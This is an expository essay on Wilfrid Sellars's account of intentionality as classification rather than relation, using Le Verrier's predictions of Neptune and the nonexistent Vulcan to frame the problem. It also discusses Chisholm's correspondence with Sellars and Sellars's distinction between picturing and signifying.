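# Aboutness as classification: Sellars's account of what a representation is of

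## What it is for a thought to be of something, and why a relation seemed to be needed

Aboutness, which philosophers usually call intentionality, is the feature of a thought, sentence or picture by which it is of or about something. A belief can be about the moon, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* notes that a table does not seem to be about anything. Most accounts of aboutness take "this thought is of the moon" to report a relation between the thought and the moon. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) held that the sentence instead classifies the thought as one of a certain kind. Two of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's thoughts show why someone would want an alternative to the relational account.

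In the summer of 1846 Le Verrier was thinking of a planet that nobody had yet identified. Uranus kept straying from its predicted path, and Le Verrier used the errors to calculate where an unseen body would have to be to cause them. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle and an assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, found a point of light that was missing from a new star chart. Le Verrier had put the planet at longitude 325° 58′ as seen from the sun, and it was at 326° 57′. Galle wrote back that "the planet whose position you predicted really exists" (translated in *The contrivance of Neptune*, Krajnović 2016).

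Thirteen years later Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving around the sun 38 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory allowed (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In his report, quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, he attributed the excess to "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets". Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote that he had watched a small dark spot cross the sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person, was convinced, and calculated an orbit for the new planet, Vulcan. He believed in Vulcan until he died in 1877, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with general relativity, which needs no extra body. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, introducing a history of the episode by William Sheehan and Tony Misch, calls the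 Neptune prediction a vindication of Newtonian dynamics and the failure over Vulcan the first step in its overthrow.

So the same astronomer used much the same reasoning to infer two planets, but only one of them existed. Yet "a thought of Neptune" and "a thought of Vulcan" seem to describe what was in his mind in the same sort of way.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The trouble comes from three claims, each of which most people would accept if they met it alone:

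1. To think of something is to stand in a relation to it.
2. A relation holds only between things that exist.
3. People sometimes think of things that do not exist.

Le Verrier thought of Vulcan. The first claim implies that he stood in a relation to Vulcan, and the second implies that Vulcan exists, but it doesn't. "Exist" here covers past and very distant things, so a thought of Julius Caesar doesn't raise this problem. Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, finds what may be the earliest version of the problem in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates argues that someone whose opinion is of what is not has an opinion of nothing, and so has no opinion at all.

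Neptune makes it hard to give up the relation, even though doing so looks like the obvious solution. Le Verrier's thought led Galle to point his telescope within a degree of the planet, and the thought was true because the planet was there. If the thought had no tie to Neptune, that success would look like luck. But if a thought of Neptune is a relation to Neptune, then "a thought of Vulcan" should describe a relation too, since the phrase has the same grammar and the thought came from the same kind of calculation. That relation would need a second item, and Vulcan does not exist. A relational account is any view on which aboutness consists in a relation between a representing (the act, state or inscription that represents) and a second item, and philosophers have proposed many candidates for that item.

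### Where the older answers found a second term

Franz Brentano, who brought the medieval notion of intentionality back into philosophy, wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". On the usual reading, though scholars dispute it, the object exists in the thinker's mind, so the thought always has something to be related to. But this gives many thoughts the wrong object. When Le Verrier asked Galle to look for a planet, he was thinking of something in the sky, not something in his own mind.

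Brentano himself moved away from any such view. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he wrote that when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, and that thinking might better be called "quasi-relational". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains how he thought it resembles a relation. When we think of John touching Mary, we think directly of John and indirectly of Mary, who also exists. When we think of Mary rejecting unicorns, we think directly of Mary and indirectly of unicorns, but only Mary has to exist. This account gives up the claim that thinking is a relation, but leaves open what thinking of Vulcan is instead and how it differs from thinking of Neptune.

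Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, kept the relation between a thought and its object but denied that both must exist. In his view an object can have properties without existing, so the golden mountain is golden, and Vulcan goes round the sun inside Mercury's orbit. Marchesi defends a modern version. He points out that "unicorns are similar to horses" seems to state a true relation even though unicorns don't exist. Uriah Kriegel, who rejects relations of this kind, reads such sentences as shorthand for what would be true if the creatures existed, which Marchesi thinks is ad hoc. Marchesi may be right that philosophers have been too quick to assume that every relation needs both its terms to exist, as hitting and kicking do. But Meinong's own theory has a further difficulty. He seems to have supposed that for any group of properties there is an object that has them. Over seventeen years,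 Le Verrier kept adjusting Vulcan's orbit as new sightings were reported. If every set of orbital figures has its own non-existent planet, it is hard to see what made all the thoughts in those years thoughts of one Vulcan.

The German logician Gottlob Frege looked for the second term among abstract things. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, yet a person can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Frege concluded that each name has a sense, which is a way of presenting the planet, as well as referring to the planet itself. The senses of words combine into a proposition, which the believer grasps. On a view of this type, "Vulcan" can have a sense although it has no bearer, so Le Verrier had something to be related to. Marchesi objects that Tim Crane's recent theory, which is along these lines, needs two relations for every thought of a real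 thing, one to the content and another to the thing. Another worry is that Le Verrier was thinking of a planet, not a sense, and that explaining his thought by a sense *of* Neptune uses the same "of" we wanted to explain.

In *Meaning and Existence*, Gustav Bergmann (1960) treated "means" as a special tie between a thought and what it is a thought of. This tie belongs to logic, unlike ordinary relations such as "left of", and can therefore hold even when the thought is false. Reinhardt Grossmann's treatment of "or", which Marchesi discusses, gives some idea of how a logical tie could do this. "Either the earth revolves around the sun or 2 + 2 = 5" joins a state of affairs that obtains with one that does not. But one can reply, as Marchesi notes, that "or" does not express a relation at all. A similar doubt applies to Bergmann's tie, since calling it a relation explains little if it no longer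 behaves like one.

Bertrand Russell denied, in effect, that Le Verrier was thinking of Vulcan at all. In Russell's view most names abbreviate descriptions, and a sentence of the form "the F is G" expresses the general claim that exactly one thing is F and that it is G:

∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

If F means "is a planet inside Mercury's orbit" and G means "disturbs Mercury", we get a complete thought that happens to be false and has no planet as its subject. This analysis probably fits Le Verrier's first conjectures rather well, but it fits other cases badly. As the Stanford entry observes, it makes "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" false, because nothing matches the description of Zeus.

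### Pawns, and what stands left of what

All these answers, apart from Brentano's late one and perhaps Russell's, assume that "of" introduces a second item. But a phrase can also classify, as chess pieces show. "This is left of that" describes a relation between two pieces, and it stops being true if somebody removes one of them. "This is a pawn" classifies a single piece. The piece counts as a pawn because players may move it straight ahead, capture with it diagonally, and exchange it for a stronger piece when it reaches the far edge. It can be boxwood, plastic, or a bottle cap replacing a lost piece. There is no further object, the Pawn, that it has to be connected to.

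There would still be no pawns without rules, a board and other pieces. Many relations therefore determine whether a piece is a pawn, but we call it a pawn to say what kind of piece it is, not to describe any of those relations.

Some names of kinds look as if they describe relations. Chess players call a pawn on the file where the queen begins the game a queen's pawn. "Queen's" helps specify the kind of pawn, and the pawn is still a queen's pawn after both queens have left the board, even though the name seems to relate it to a queen.

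Two logical tests show the difference. Both come, in roughly this form, from Roderick Chisholm, who made intentionality a central topic of English-language philosophy in the 1950s.

The existence test is whether one may infer that the second thing exists. Chisholm's examples in *Perceiving* are about the Greek philosopher Diogenes. If Diogenes sits in his tub, there is a tub, but if he looks for an honest man, there may or may not be one. Chisholm's exact condition is a little stronger. Neither the sentence nor its denial may imply that there is, or that there isn't, anything to which the name or description applies. "Galle observed Neptune" implies that there is a Neptune, but neither "Le Verrier thought of Vulcan" nor its denial implies that there is or isn't a Vulcan.

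The substitution test is whether a true sentence stays true when one name for a thing is swapped for another. "Left of" passes the test, because if *a* is left of *b*, and *b* is *c*, then *a* is left of *c*. Chisholm gives an example in which thought fails it. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, although Eisenhower was that man. Similarly, in August 1846 Le Verrier believed that a planet beyond Uranus was disturbing it. That planet was the point of light missing from the Berlin chart, but it doesn't follow that he believed a point of light missing from the Berlin chart was disturbing Uranus. Unlike believing, seeing in one sense passes the test. Krajnović reports that James Challis, the astronomer at Cambridge, observed Neptune three times that summer without recognising it. Neptune was the planet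 disturbing Uranus, so Challis saw the planet disturbing Uranus, whatever he took it to be.

The substitution test matters more for the argument than the existence test because it challenges the relational view even when the object exists, but it isn't decisive. Marchesi can answer that thinking "Saint Petersburg" and thinking "Leningrad" are two relations that share one term, a Russian city. We can also properly say that Le Verrier had been thinking all along of the very point of light that Galle found. On that reading, the substitution preserves truth and "of" looks like a relation again. Neptune is therefore a harder case than Vulcan, which doesn't exist, for anyone who wants "of" to classify.

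The tests also fail to pick out only the mental, which is what Chisholm wanted them to do. Niel, in *From Mental Phenomena to Propositional Attitudes*, complains that Chisholm turned Brentano's thesis about conscious life into one about sentences. Some sentences that have nothing to do with thought also pass the tests, such as statements of natural law. Suppose it is a law of nature that all Ps are Q, and that everything Q happens to be R. It doesn't follow that it is a law that all Ps are R. For the present purpose, it is enough that the tests show that a statement of what a thought is of does not behave like a statement that one thing is left of another. Anyone who thinks it instead classifies the thought, as "pawn" classifies a chess piece, must still say what the kinds are.

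### What sorts of thing there are to classify

Every time Le Verrier wrote "Vulcan" he produced a new token, a particular inscription. The kind to which such tokens belong is a type. Tokens can be sorted into types by how they look or by the job they do, and the quarrel over naming the planet discovered in 1846 shows that the results can differ. Challis and his colleague John Couch Adams proposed "Oceanus", while François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory, said he would always call it "Le Verrier". These two names and "Neptune" look nothing alike, but they did much the same job, since each was used to name the planet. Arago's name for it also looked exactly like the astronomer's surname, which had the different job of naming a person.

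That job is the token's role: what prompts it, what follows from it and what action it leads to. Le Verrier's thoughts of Vulcan had all three, even though the planet did not exist. The extra 38 arcseconds and the doctor's report prompted them. They implied that a small dark disc should cross the sun from time to time, and they led him to predict dates when astronomers might see it.

We also need to distinguish using a word from mentioning it. In "Neptune is far from the sun" we use the word "Neptune" to talk about a planet. In "'Neptune' has seven letters" we mention the word, as the quotation marks show. A relational account normally treats "Vulcan" in "a thought of Vulcan" as a name in ordinary use, and so needs something for the name to refer to. If the phrase classifies the thought, "Vulcan" must have a different function there, as "queen's" does in "queen's pawn". That function can't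 be simply to mention the English word, because someone with no word spelt that way could think of Vulcan.

The same difficulty arises for language. Chisholm pointed out that "In German, *Einhorn* designates unicorns" is true and does not imply that there are any unicorns. "Designates" fails the existence test just as "thinks of" does, so anyone who explains the aboutness of thoughts by the meaning of words must also explain "designates".

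The question is therefore whether "of" in "a thought of Vulcan" can classify the thought, as "pawn" classifies a chess piece, instead of relating it to something, as "left of" would. The same question arises for "a thought of Neptune", where there is a planet for the thought to be related to.

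## 1948–1958: from the meaning of words to the content of thoughts

Sellars approached thoughts through words, so he had to explain "means" before he could explain what thoughts are about. By 1956 he held that statements such as "*Einhorn* means unicorn" do not report a relation. He then extended this account to thoughts with a story about people who think but do not yet know that they do.

Sellars took about ten years to reach this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on him, he had suffered from writer's block for years and overcame it after the war by writing for up to ten hours a day, however little he produced. After many drafts, he completed "Realism and the New Way of Words" (1948). The title plays on "the new way of ideas", a name that John Locke's critics gave to his philosophy, in which a word gets its meaning from an idea in the speaker's mind. Sellars wanted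 to start from words instead. In his papers of the late 1940s, he treated "means" and "true" as terms for talking about a language, and denied that psychologists could define them by studying what goes on in people who understand a word. These papers are very abstract and hardly mention speakers. "Inference and Meaning" (1953) brought speakers in by tying the meaning of a word to the inferences people draw with it. "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) added what prompts people to use a word and what they go on to do.

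### "Rot" means red

The best-known statement of the result is section 31 of a long essay that began as three London lectures in March 1956. There Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, sets two sentences side by side:

- "Rot" (in German) means red.
- Cowley adjoins Oxford.

The sentence about Cowley describes a relation between two places. The sentence about "rot" seems to have the same form, with a verb between two terms. If we assume it does, the obvious thing for "rot" to be related to is the colour red. Association is an obvious candidate for the relation, since Germans learn to say "rot" when there are red things in front of them. H. H. Price, an Oxford philosopher who had influenced Sellars when Sellars was a student, called the resulting theory the thermometer view. It holds that "red" means what it does because it has the grammar of a predicate and because people produce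 it in response to red things, much as mercury rises in response to heat.

Sellars accepts that "rot" could not mean red unless Germans associated it with red things, but he denies that "'Rot' means red" is a short way of stating that association. A listener who already knows how to use "red" learns from the sentence that "rot" does the same job in German. A listener who knew no English would learn nothing from it, however many red things he had seen. The speaker exhibits the word "red", which Sellars calls a unique way of using a word, different from mentioning it or describing something as red. He later invented a notation for this use, dot quotation.

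Most of the argument's force comes from another German word, "und". "'Und' means and" is just as true as "'Rot' means red", but no parent can teach a child "und" by pointing at something. If meaning is a relation between a word and an object, then either "und" stands for an abstract object, Conjunction, or "means" has a different sense in the two sentences. Sellars avoids both options by holding that in each case the speaker is saying that a German word does the same job as an English one, though the job of "und" is very different from that of "rot". On this account, "'Einhorn' means unicorn" can also be true without there being any unicorns.

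Doing the same job is itself a relation, in this case between "rot" and "red". This is compatible with treating meaning as classification, because classifying a word can depend on relations, just as classifying a pawn does. The relation that caused trouble was supposed to connect a word with something that isn't a word, such as a colour or a unicorn.

A more serious gap in the essay is that Sellars had no worked-out answer in 1956 to what someone states by saying "'Rot' means red." He writes that the sentence is a device for "conveying the information" that the two words play the same role. But a speaker can convey something without stating it, as a host who says "It's getting late" may convey that the guests should go home. Sellars does add that "'Es regnet' means it is raining" implies that the causes and effects of "Es regnet" in Germany parallel those of "It is raining" among English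 speakers. The sentence would be useless without this implication, but in his view it is not an abbreviated report of those causes and effects.

### What "red" does

The job that "rot" and "red" share has three parts, corresponding to three kinds of move a speaker can make with a word.

One kind of move goes from the world into language. A shopper sees a ripe tomato in good light and says "This is red" without inferring it from anything else she believes. The tomato and her training are enough to produce the remark. An owner could also train a parrot to squawk "This is red" at tomatoes, but the parrot would not thereby be calling anything red. This counts against the thermometer view, which takes such trained responses to be nearly all there is to the meaning of "red".

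The shopper can also infer one statement from another. She can go from "This is red" to "This is coloured" or "This isn't green all over", and from "This is scarlet" to "This is red". The parrot may respond to tomatoes as reliably as she does, but it can't make any of these inferences.

Finally, she can move from language into action, as when she says "I'll take the red one" and reaches for it. The entry on Sellars describes the general case as someone announcing a resolution and then trying to carry it out. The word "red" affects which tomato she picks up, even though it is not an instruction.

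"And" is also used in reports and resolutions, but its identity as a word depends only on rules for moves within language, such as the move from "It is red and round" to "It is red". Sellars can therefore describe its role as purely formal, while "red" also serves as an observation word.

The moves within language need the most explanation. Some inferences are good because of their form alone. "It is red and round, so it is red" stays good whatever adjectives replace "red" and "round". But "This is red, so it is coloured" depends on the word "red", since "This is heavy, so it is coloured" has the same form and is a bad inference. Sellars calls inferences that depend on the particular words material inferences.

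Sellars thinks that a material inference, such as the one from "This is red" to "This is coloured", doesn't depend on an extra premise, because accepting it is part of knowing what "red" means. Many logicians would say that it is a formal inference with a missing premise, "Everything red is coloured". But suppose someone agrees that a tomato is red and wonders whether it has a colour. It seems more likely that he hasn't learned what "red" means than that he needs another fact about red things.

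"Inference and Meaning" adds an argument from claims about what would be the case. Suppose that every coin in Anna's pocket is copper. It doesn't follow that a silver coin on the table would be copper if it were in her pocket. But a green tomato would still be coloured if it were red, so the claim about the tomato must rest on more than the fact that all actual red things are coloured. Sellars proposes that when we say what would be the case, we are endorsing an inference, here the one from "red" to "coloured". If so, we need material inferences to talk about what would happen.

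This is convincing for "red" and "coloured". But Sellars also counts "It is raining, so the street will be wet" as a material inference that bears on meaning. A man from a town with covered streets won't draw it, yet it seems natural to say that he means the same thing by "rain" and knows something different about streets. If every such inference helped determine what a word means, two people who disagreed about drainage would never mean quite the same thing by "rain", and the German "rot" would never mean exactly "red". Sellars can reply that the roles only have to be similar in the relevant respects. That is probably good enough for translation, where we often accept a near match, but it means there may be no sharp answer to whether two words mean the same.

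Sellars warns that we can't tell from the truth of "'Rot' means red" how complicated the role of "red" is. He thinks nobody understands the word without knowing a great deal that earlier empiricists would have regarded as incidental to it.

### Why having a thought is not enough

So far this is a theory of speech, but Le Verrier must have spent many hours thinking about Mercury's orbit without saying a word. Sellars considers several ways in which recent empiricists had tried to explain such silent thinking. One was to say that thinking is talking, but people don't talk nearly enough for that, and Sellars doesn't believe they would even if we counted the words they hear in their heads. Another was to follow the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that much of our talk about minds is about how people behave and would behave. On this type of view,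 to say that Le Verrier was thinking is to say that he was disposed to act intelligently. Sellars suspects that this is circular, because we have to mention thinking to explain what makes a non-habitual action intelligent.

He therefore sides with the older tradition, which held that thoughts are inner episodes and that speech expresses them. We have a special access to our own thoughts, he agrees, though he adds that it sometimes fails and sometimes misleads us. He parts from the tradition over how we come to know that there are such episodes. It can seem that there is nothing to explain here, since a person who has a thought surely knows what a thought is. Sellars's name for the general assumption behind this is "the Myth of the Given", and he first attacks it in the case of sensation. He finds that the philosophers he is criticising are committed to three claims:

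1. Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
3. People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the other. Most empiricists would be reluctant to give up claim 3, and Sellars keeps it. A baby looking at a tomato may have a sensation of red, but it doesn't know that anything is red until it has learned a good deal. Sellars thinks we miss this because we imagine a child learning to speak as if it were one of us in a strange forest on a dark night. We would see little there, but we would already know what trees and paths are.

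If people have to learn to classify things as red, presumably they also have to learn to classify things as thoughts, and having thoughts isn't enough to teach them how. Then where could the concept of a thought have come from?

### Jones and the hidden speech

Sellars answers with what he calls a piece of "anthropological science fiction". It begins with people who already have a language, which he calls Rylean, but can use it to describe only public objects and their public properties. They can use "and", "not" and "all", and talk about what would happen if things were different. So they can say that Dick would run if he saw a bear, but not that Dick is thinking about bears.

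Sellars first adds to this language a way of talking about the meaning of what people say. The people in his story could already treat one another's remarks as causes, effects and signs of other things. Now they can also say that a remark means such-and-such, that it is about the moon, or that it is true. This gives them a notion of aboutness, though so far they apply it only to speech.

Then they learn to make theories, which explain what they observe by supposing that there are things they can't observe. Sellars says that people usually do this with a model, something familiar that the unobserved things are supposed to resemble. The model needs a commentary on where the resemblance stops. In the theory of gases, for instance, molecules are like tiny balls flying about and colliding, but the resemblance doesn't extend to colour.

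At this point a genius called Jones appears. He notices that people often behave intelligently without saying anything. When a hungry man says "Here is something to eat" and eats it, the remark seems to help explain what he does. But he often eats just as sensibly in silence. Jones suggests that in both cases something goes on inside the man that is like saying "Here is something to eat", and that this inner episode is the real cause of his eating. When the man does speak, the remark is the last stage of a process that began with the inner episode. Jones calls these episodes thoughts.

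Jones models thoughts on speech, so people can classify thoughts in the ways they already classify speech. They had been saying that Dick's remarks were about the moon, and now they can say that his thoughts are too. The commentary on the model limits the analogy, so thoughts involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. Jones also doesn't mean the words we sometimes hear in our heads, since nobody in the story has the concept of a mental image yet. The theory doesn't specify what thoughts are made of. Jones knows nothing about brains, but Sellars points out that thoughts might still turn out to be events in the brain, just as chemists could have had a good theory of chemical behaviour before anyone discovered the electrical facts underlying it.

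For now, nobody can observe a thought. Tom infers from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain. Dick can infer the same about himself when he notices that he has picked up an umbrella. Then Jones starts to train him, applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour bears this out, and frowning when it doesn't. After a while Dick can say what he is thinking, fairly reliably, without checking what he is doing. People begin to remark that each of them has a special access to his own thoughts.

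Neptune was also first inferred and later observed. Le Verrier inferred it, and Galle could then look and report where it was. Thoughts differ in that only Dick can report Dick's thoughts directly. But when he does so, he uses a concept that he shares with Tom and that both of them first applied on the evidence of behaviour. This is what Sellars means when he says that concepts of thoughts are as intersubjective as the concept of a positron. The idea that behaviour is evidence of thought belongs to the concept from the start, and direct reporting comes later and depends on it. So we don't each first learn from our own case what a thought is and then guess that other people have them too.

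The story also suggests that when we say Le Verrier was thinking of Vulcan, we are saying that something went on in him of the same kind, in the relevant respects, as a remark using the name "Vulcan". Such a remark has its meaning because of its role, and the role doesn't require a planet. We classify a thought of Neptune in the same way, although Neptune exists and matters to whether the thought is true. The 1956 essay doesn't analyze the word "of" in detail, so this is still more of a plan than a finished theory.

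The plan does not cover every use of "of". Sellars warns against assuming that "a sensation of a red triangle" works like "a thought of a celestial city". Jones later produces a theory of sensations, modelled on inner copies of the things we see, such as a red triangular wafer, rather than on speech. The theory claims that sensations resemble and differ from one another in a pattern that matches the one among visible colours and shapes, though the sensation itself is neither red nor triangular. Sellars thinks that philosophers have repeatedly confused the two kinds of "of", crediting sensations with the aboutness of thoughts and then taking thoughts to be something we simply feel, as we feel an itch.

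### Prior in knowing, prior in being

The people in Sellars's story were thinking before Jones was born, and their thoughts were already causing what they said. Otherwise Jones would have had nothing to discover. So Sellars doesn't believe that people in prehistory talked first and began to think only after Jones. The essay leaves room for the view that children acquire the ability to think as they learn to speak, but the story doesn't depend on that view.

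Sellars models the concept of thought on speech, but he does not claim that thinking is a kind of talking. Similarly, molecules are not billiard balls, even if someone who had never come across anything like a ball would find it hard to form the concept of a molecule.

Sellars puts the point with a distinction that goes back to Aristotle. One thing is prior to another *in the order of being* if the other depends on it to exist or occur. One thing is prior to another *in the order of knowing* (Sellars also says "conceiving") if we can have the concept of it without the concept of the other, but not the other way round. The two orders can run in opposite directions. Neptune pulled Uranus off its predicted course, so the planet was prior to the deviations in the order of being. But Le Verrier had to start from the deviations, which he could describe without the concept of an eighth planet, so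 they were prior in the order of knowing.

Sellars thinks that thoughts come first in the order of being, because they cause what we say, but that speech comes first in the order of knowing, because we understand what a thought is by comparing it with a remark. This distinction lets him agree that speech expresses thought and, without contradicting himself, deny that we must explain the meaning of words by what thoughts are about.

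### Chisholm's objection

Chisholm saw the distinction but was not satisfied. He had already asked whether a theory of how signs work could refute Brentano's thesis that only mental phenomena are about things, in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952). After reading Sellars's essay, he wrote to Sellars in the summer of 1956, and the two exchanged letters until the autumn. Feigl, Scriven and Maxwell (1958) published the letters in *Concepts, Theories, and the Mind-Body Problem*.

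The two men had a good deal in common. Neither thought that we could translate talk of thinking and believing into talk of behaviour, a point that the Japanese article *意味と志向性* ("Meaning and Intentionality") brings out well. They disagreed about which kind of aboutness explains the other. Chisholm set out his side in a series of short claims, which come to this:

1. Thoughts are about things.
2. Words and sentences are also about things.
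3. Nothing else is.
4. Thoughts would be about things even if there were no language.
5. If there were no thoughts, words and sentences would not be about anything.
6. So thoughts are the source of all aboutness.

Claim 5 is hard to deny. If there were no people and the wind scratched the letters "Hund" in the sand, they would not mean dog. Claim 4 is more doubtful. Chisholm allowed that our thoughts would be much cruder without language, and Sellars would ask how much of them would be left. But even if Sellars accepted all six claims, they would only show that thought is prior in the order of being, which he had already said himself.

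Chisholm also needs to get from a claim about where aboutness comes from to a claim about what "means" means. He took "'Hund' means dog" to mean that German speakers use "Hund" to express their thoughts about dogs. Sellars replied by citing the people who live before Jones in his story. They think and can say what one another's words mean, but they don't know that they think. If such people are possible, they can't be talking about thoughts when they say what a word means.

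Chisholm doubted that this was possible. He suggested that if these people reflected a little on what they were saying about words, they would see that it entailed something about the speakers' thoughts. Sellars could have answered from his treatment of "Es regnet", since a statement about meaning can imply much that it does not state. Even if no word has a meaning unless somebody thinks, people could say what a word means without recognizing this. Similarly, a planet strays from its predicted path only if something pulls it, but astronomers could say that Uranus had strayed before they knew what was pulling it.

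Sellars held that talk about meaning, such as "'Hund' means dog", is as distinct from describing and explaining facts as the language of prescribing and justifying is. This explains why he didn't expect to define "means" in terms of behaviour. But it also allows Chisholm to object that if we can't explain "means" by behaviour, and Sellars won't let us explain it by thoughts, it begins to look like another unexplained word for aboutness.

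The letters end there, without agreement. Noras (2004), in *Sellars vs. Chisholm on Thinking, Introspection, and Language*, concludes that Chisholm mostly states his own position and never directly confronts the method behind the story of Jones. That seems right about the six claims, which do not address the order of knowing. It is a little unfair to the question about what the people in the story would notice if they reflected, because the whole story depends on the answer. Chisholm did not change his mind. Nearly thirty years later, in *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), he still maintained that "Pferd" refers to horses in so far as people use it to express thoughts directed upon horses.

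That formula doesn't help with Vulcan. If "Vulcan" has its meaning because Le Verrier used it to express thoughts directed upon Vulcan, we still have to explain how a thought can be directed upon a planet that isn't there. Chisholm is prepared to treat this directedness as basic. Sellars at least offers an explanation, and it applies to Neptune and Vulcan alike. His story also shows that Chisholm's further step doesn't follow from the six claims, since thought could be the source of all meaning without being what we talk about when we say what a word means.

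Sellars's story doesn't show that people could get as far as he takes them before Jones arrives. They have to tell speech from mere noise, and they have to know when to take it seriously. Suppose an actor on a sunny stage cries "It's raining!" The people in the story can point out that he isn't looking for shelter and that he would say something different in the street. A careful liar, who says that it is raining and carries an umbrella to back it up, is harder for them. We would say that he doesn't believe it. They would have to find some difference in what he would do if, say, he were sure that nobody was watching, and even "sure" is a word they don't have yet. If they can't make such distinctions without already crediting one another with beliefs, then Chisholm is right and they had the concept of thought all along. Sellars needs to describe the role of a word, and the difference between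 using it correctly and misusing it, without relying on what speakers believe or intend.

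## 1960–1962: meaning something distinguished from mapping it

By 1956 Sellars had connected words to the world through what prompts people to use them and what people then do, but he hadn't explained what this connection achieves. Even if saying that Le Verrier's letter was about Neptune doesn't report a relation, his figures must have been related to the planet in some way, or Galle would have found it only by luck.

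Sellars described a relation he called picturing in "Being and Being Known", a 1960 paper for the American Catholic Philosophical Association. His favourite example was the correspondence between a map and the country it maps. He thought philosophers had long confused picturing with signifying, his word for having a meaning. In "Truth and 'Correspondence'" (1962) he used the distinction to work out what is right in the old idea that true statements correspond to the world.

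### How a mind takes on the form of a horse

The 1960 paper begins with Thomas Aquinas, who took from Aristotle the idea that a mind knows a thing by taking on its form. Aristotle compared perceiving to wax taking the shape of a signet ring without taking any of the gold. Similarly, whatever makes a horse a horse is supposed to be present in someone thinking of a horse, but without the horse's matter and with a different kind of existence, so the thinker doesn't become a horse.

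Sellars thought Aquinas was partly right. For Aquinas, thoughts of different things are themselves different in kind, which is close to Sellars's own view that we classify a thought when we say what it is of. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore had instead described the awareness of blue and the awareness of green as alike in themselves and different only in their objects. If thoughts differ only in their relation to their objects, a thought of Vulcan, which does not exist, is a puzzle again.

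Sellars objected to the scholastic account of how the form gets into the mind. Aquinas thought that the senses receive the forms of things and that the intellect then abstracts its concepts from them. Sellars allows that someone looking at a red triangle has a sensation whose structure in some way matches the triangle's. But this match doesn't supply the concept, since the baby with the tomato also had a sensation of red and didn't know that anything was red.

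"Sharing a form" covers two kinds of agreement. "Pferd" and "horse" agree because they do the same job, despite looking and sounding different. A map and a county agree because the marks on the paper stand to one another as the towns do. Sellars treats the first as a matter of signifying, which he analysed in detail over the next decade, and the second as picturing. He thinks a mind that knows the world has to do both. Considered as a thing in nature, he says, the intellect is the central nervous system. He expected cybernetics, then a new science of self-regulating machines, to help explain how patterns in the brain could picture the world.

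### The robot and its tape

Sellars imagines an "anthropoid robot of the future" to show how picturing works without assuming that anything has a meaning. The robot sends out radiation and detects what bounces back. Different patterns of returning radiation make it print different records on a tape, such as "triangular object at place *p*, time *t*". It can replay and scan the tape, which becomes a fuller record of its surroundings as it moves about.

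The robot can also derive new records from existing ones by logic and arithmetic, and it can generalize. Suppose the tape contains several pairs of records in which lightning at *p* and *t* goes with thunder a little way off and a little later, at *p* + Δ*p* and *t* + Δ*t*. If no pair has the lightning going with quiet, the robot prints a record saying that such thunder always follows such lightning. Its wiring must also make it cancel the generalization if a contrary pair turns up later.

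Finally, the robot prints general resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A", and whenever it prints "I shall now do A", it does A. It therefore has a counterpart for everything the shopper did with the word "red" when she reported the tomato's colour, drew conclusions from it and picked the tomato up. Sellars puts "sentence" in quotation marks when writing about the robot because he wants to describe what the tape does before deciding whether anything on it has a meaning.

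Sellars insists that the patterns on the tape picture the robot's surroundings because of the way the rest of the machine adds marks, scans them and responds to them, not "merely by virtue of being patterns on the tape". If someone cut out the tape, it would be a strip of paper with ink on it. Sellars compares the tape to the groove of a gramophone record, which pictures a piece of music only given certain ways of making and playing records.

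Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, point out that the records of particular flashes and claps of thunder on the tape picture something, but the generalization about lightning does not. They also stress that the picture covers time as well as space. A traveller who wants to get from Urbana to Chicago needs to represent leaving at a certain time and arriving some hours later, and someone who wants to light a match needs to represent the flame as coming after the striking.

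Sellars's robot drew on earlier ideas. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman had argued from experiments with rats in mazes that an animal has a map-like model of its surroundings, which it tests and revises as it goes, rather than merely repeating movements that earned it food. Sellars was referring to such maps by 1949, eleven years before he wrote about picturing. Sachs, in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, adds the influence of the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on feedback, in which the results of a machine's behaviour alter what it does next. He interprets picturing as a feedback cycle and signifying as coordination between several systems, each running such cycles. If this is right, signifying does depend on relations, but they hold among those who represent, not between a thinker and Vulcan.

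### Why the tape does not picture facts

Sellars took the word "picture" from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), which treats a sentence as a picture of how things stand. Sellars thought it was a mistake to understand this as a correspondence between sentences and facts, though that is the natural interpretation. Unlike a tomato, the fact that the tomato is on the table can't move, and we can specify that fact only by using the sentence we were trying to connect with the world.

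A formula from the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth has the same limitation. The proposition that the tomato is on the table is true if and only if the tomato is on the table, and the same holds for any other proposition. Shapiro explains in *Sellars, Truth Pluralism, and Truth Relativism* that Sellars accepted all such equivalences but thought they did not support the view that truth is correspondence, because people who reject that view accept them too.

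In "Truth and 'Correspondence'" Sellars therefore treats picturing as a relation between objects. It relates linguistic tokens, considered simply as noises and ink marks with causes and effects, to things like tomatoes and tables. He calls tokens considered in this way natural-linguistic objects.

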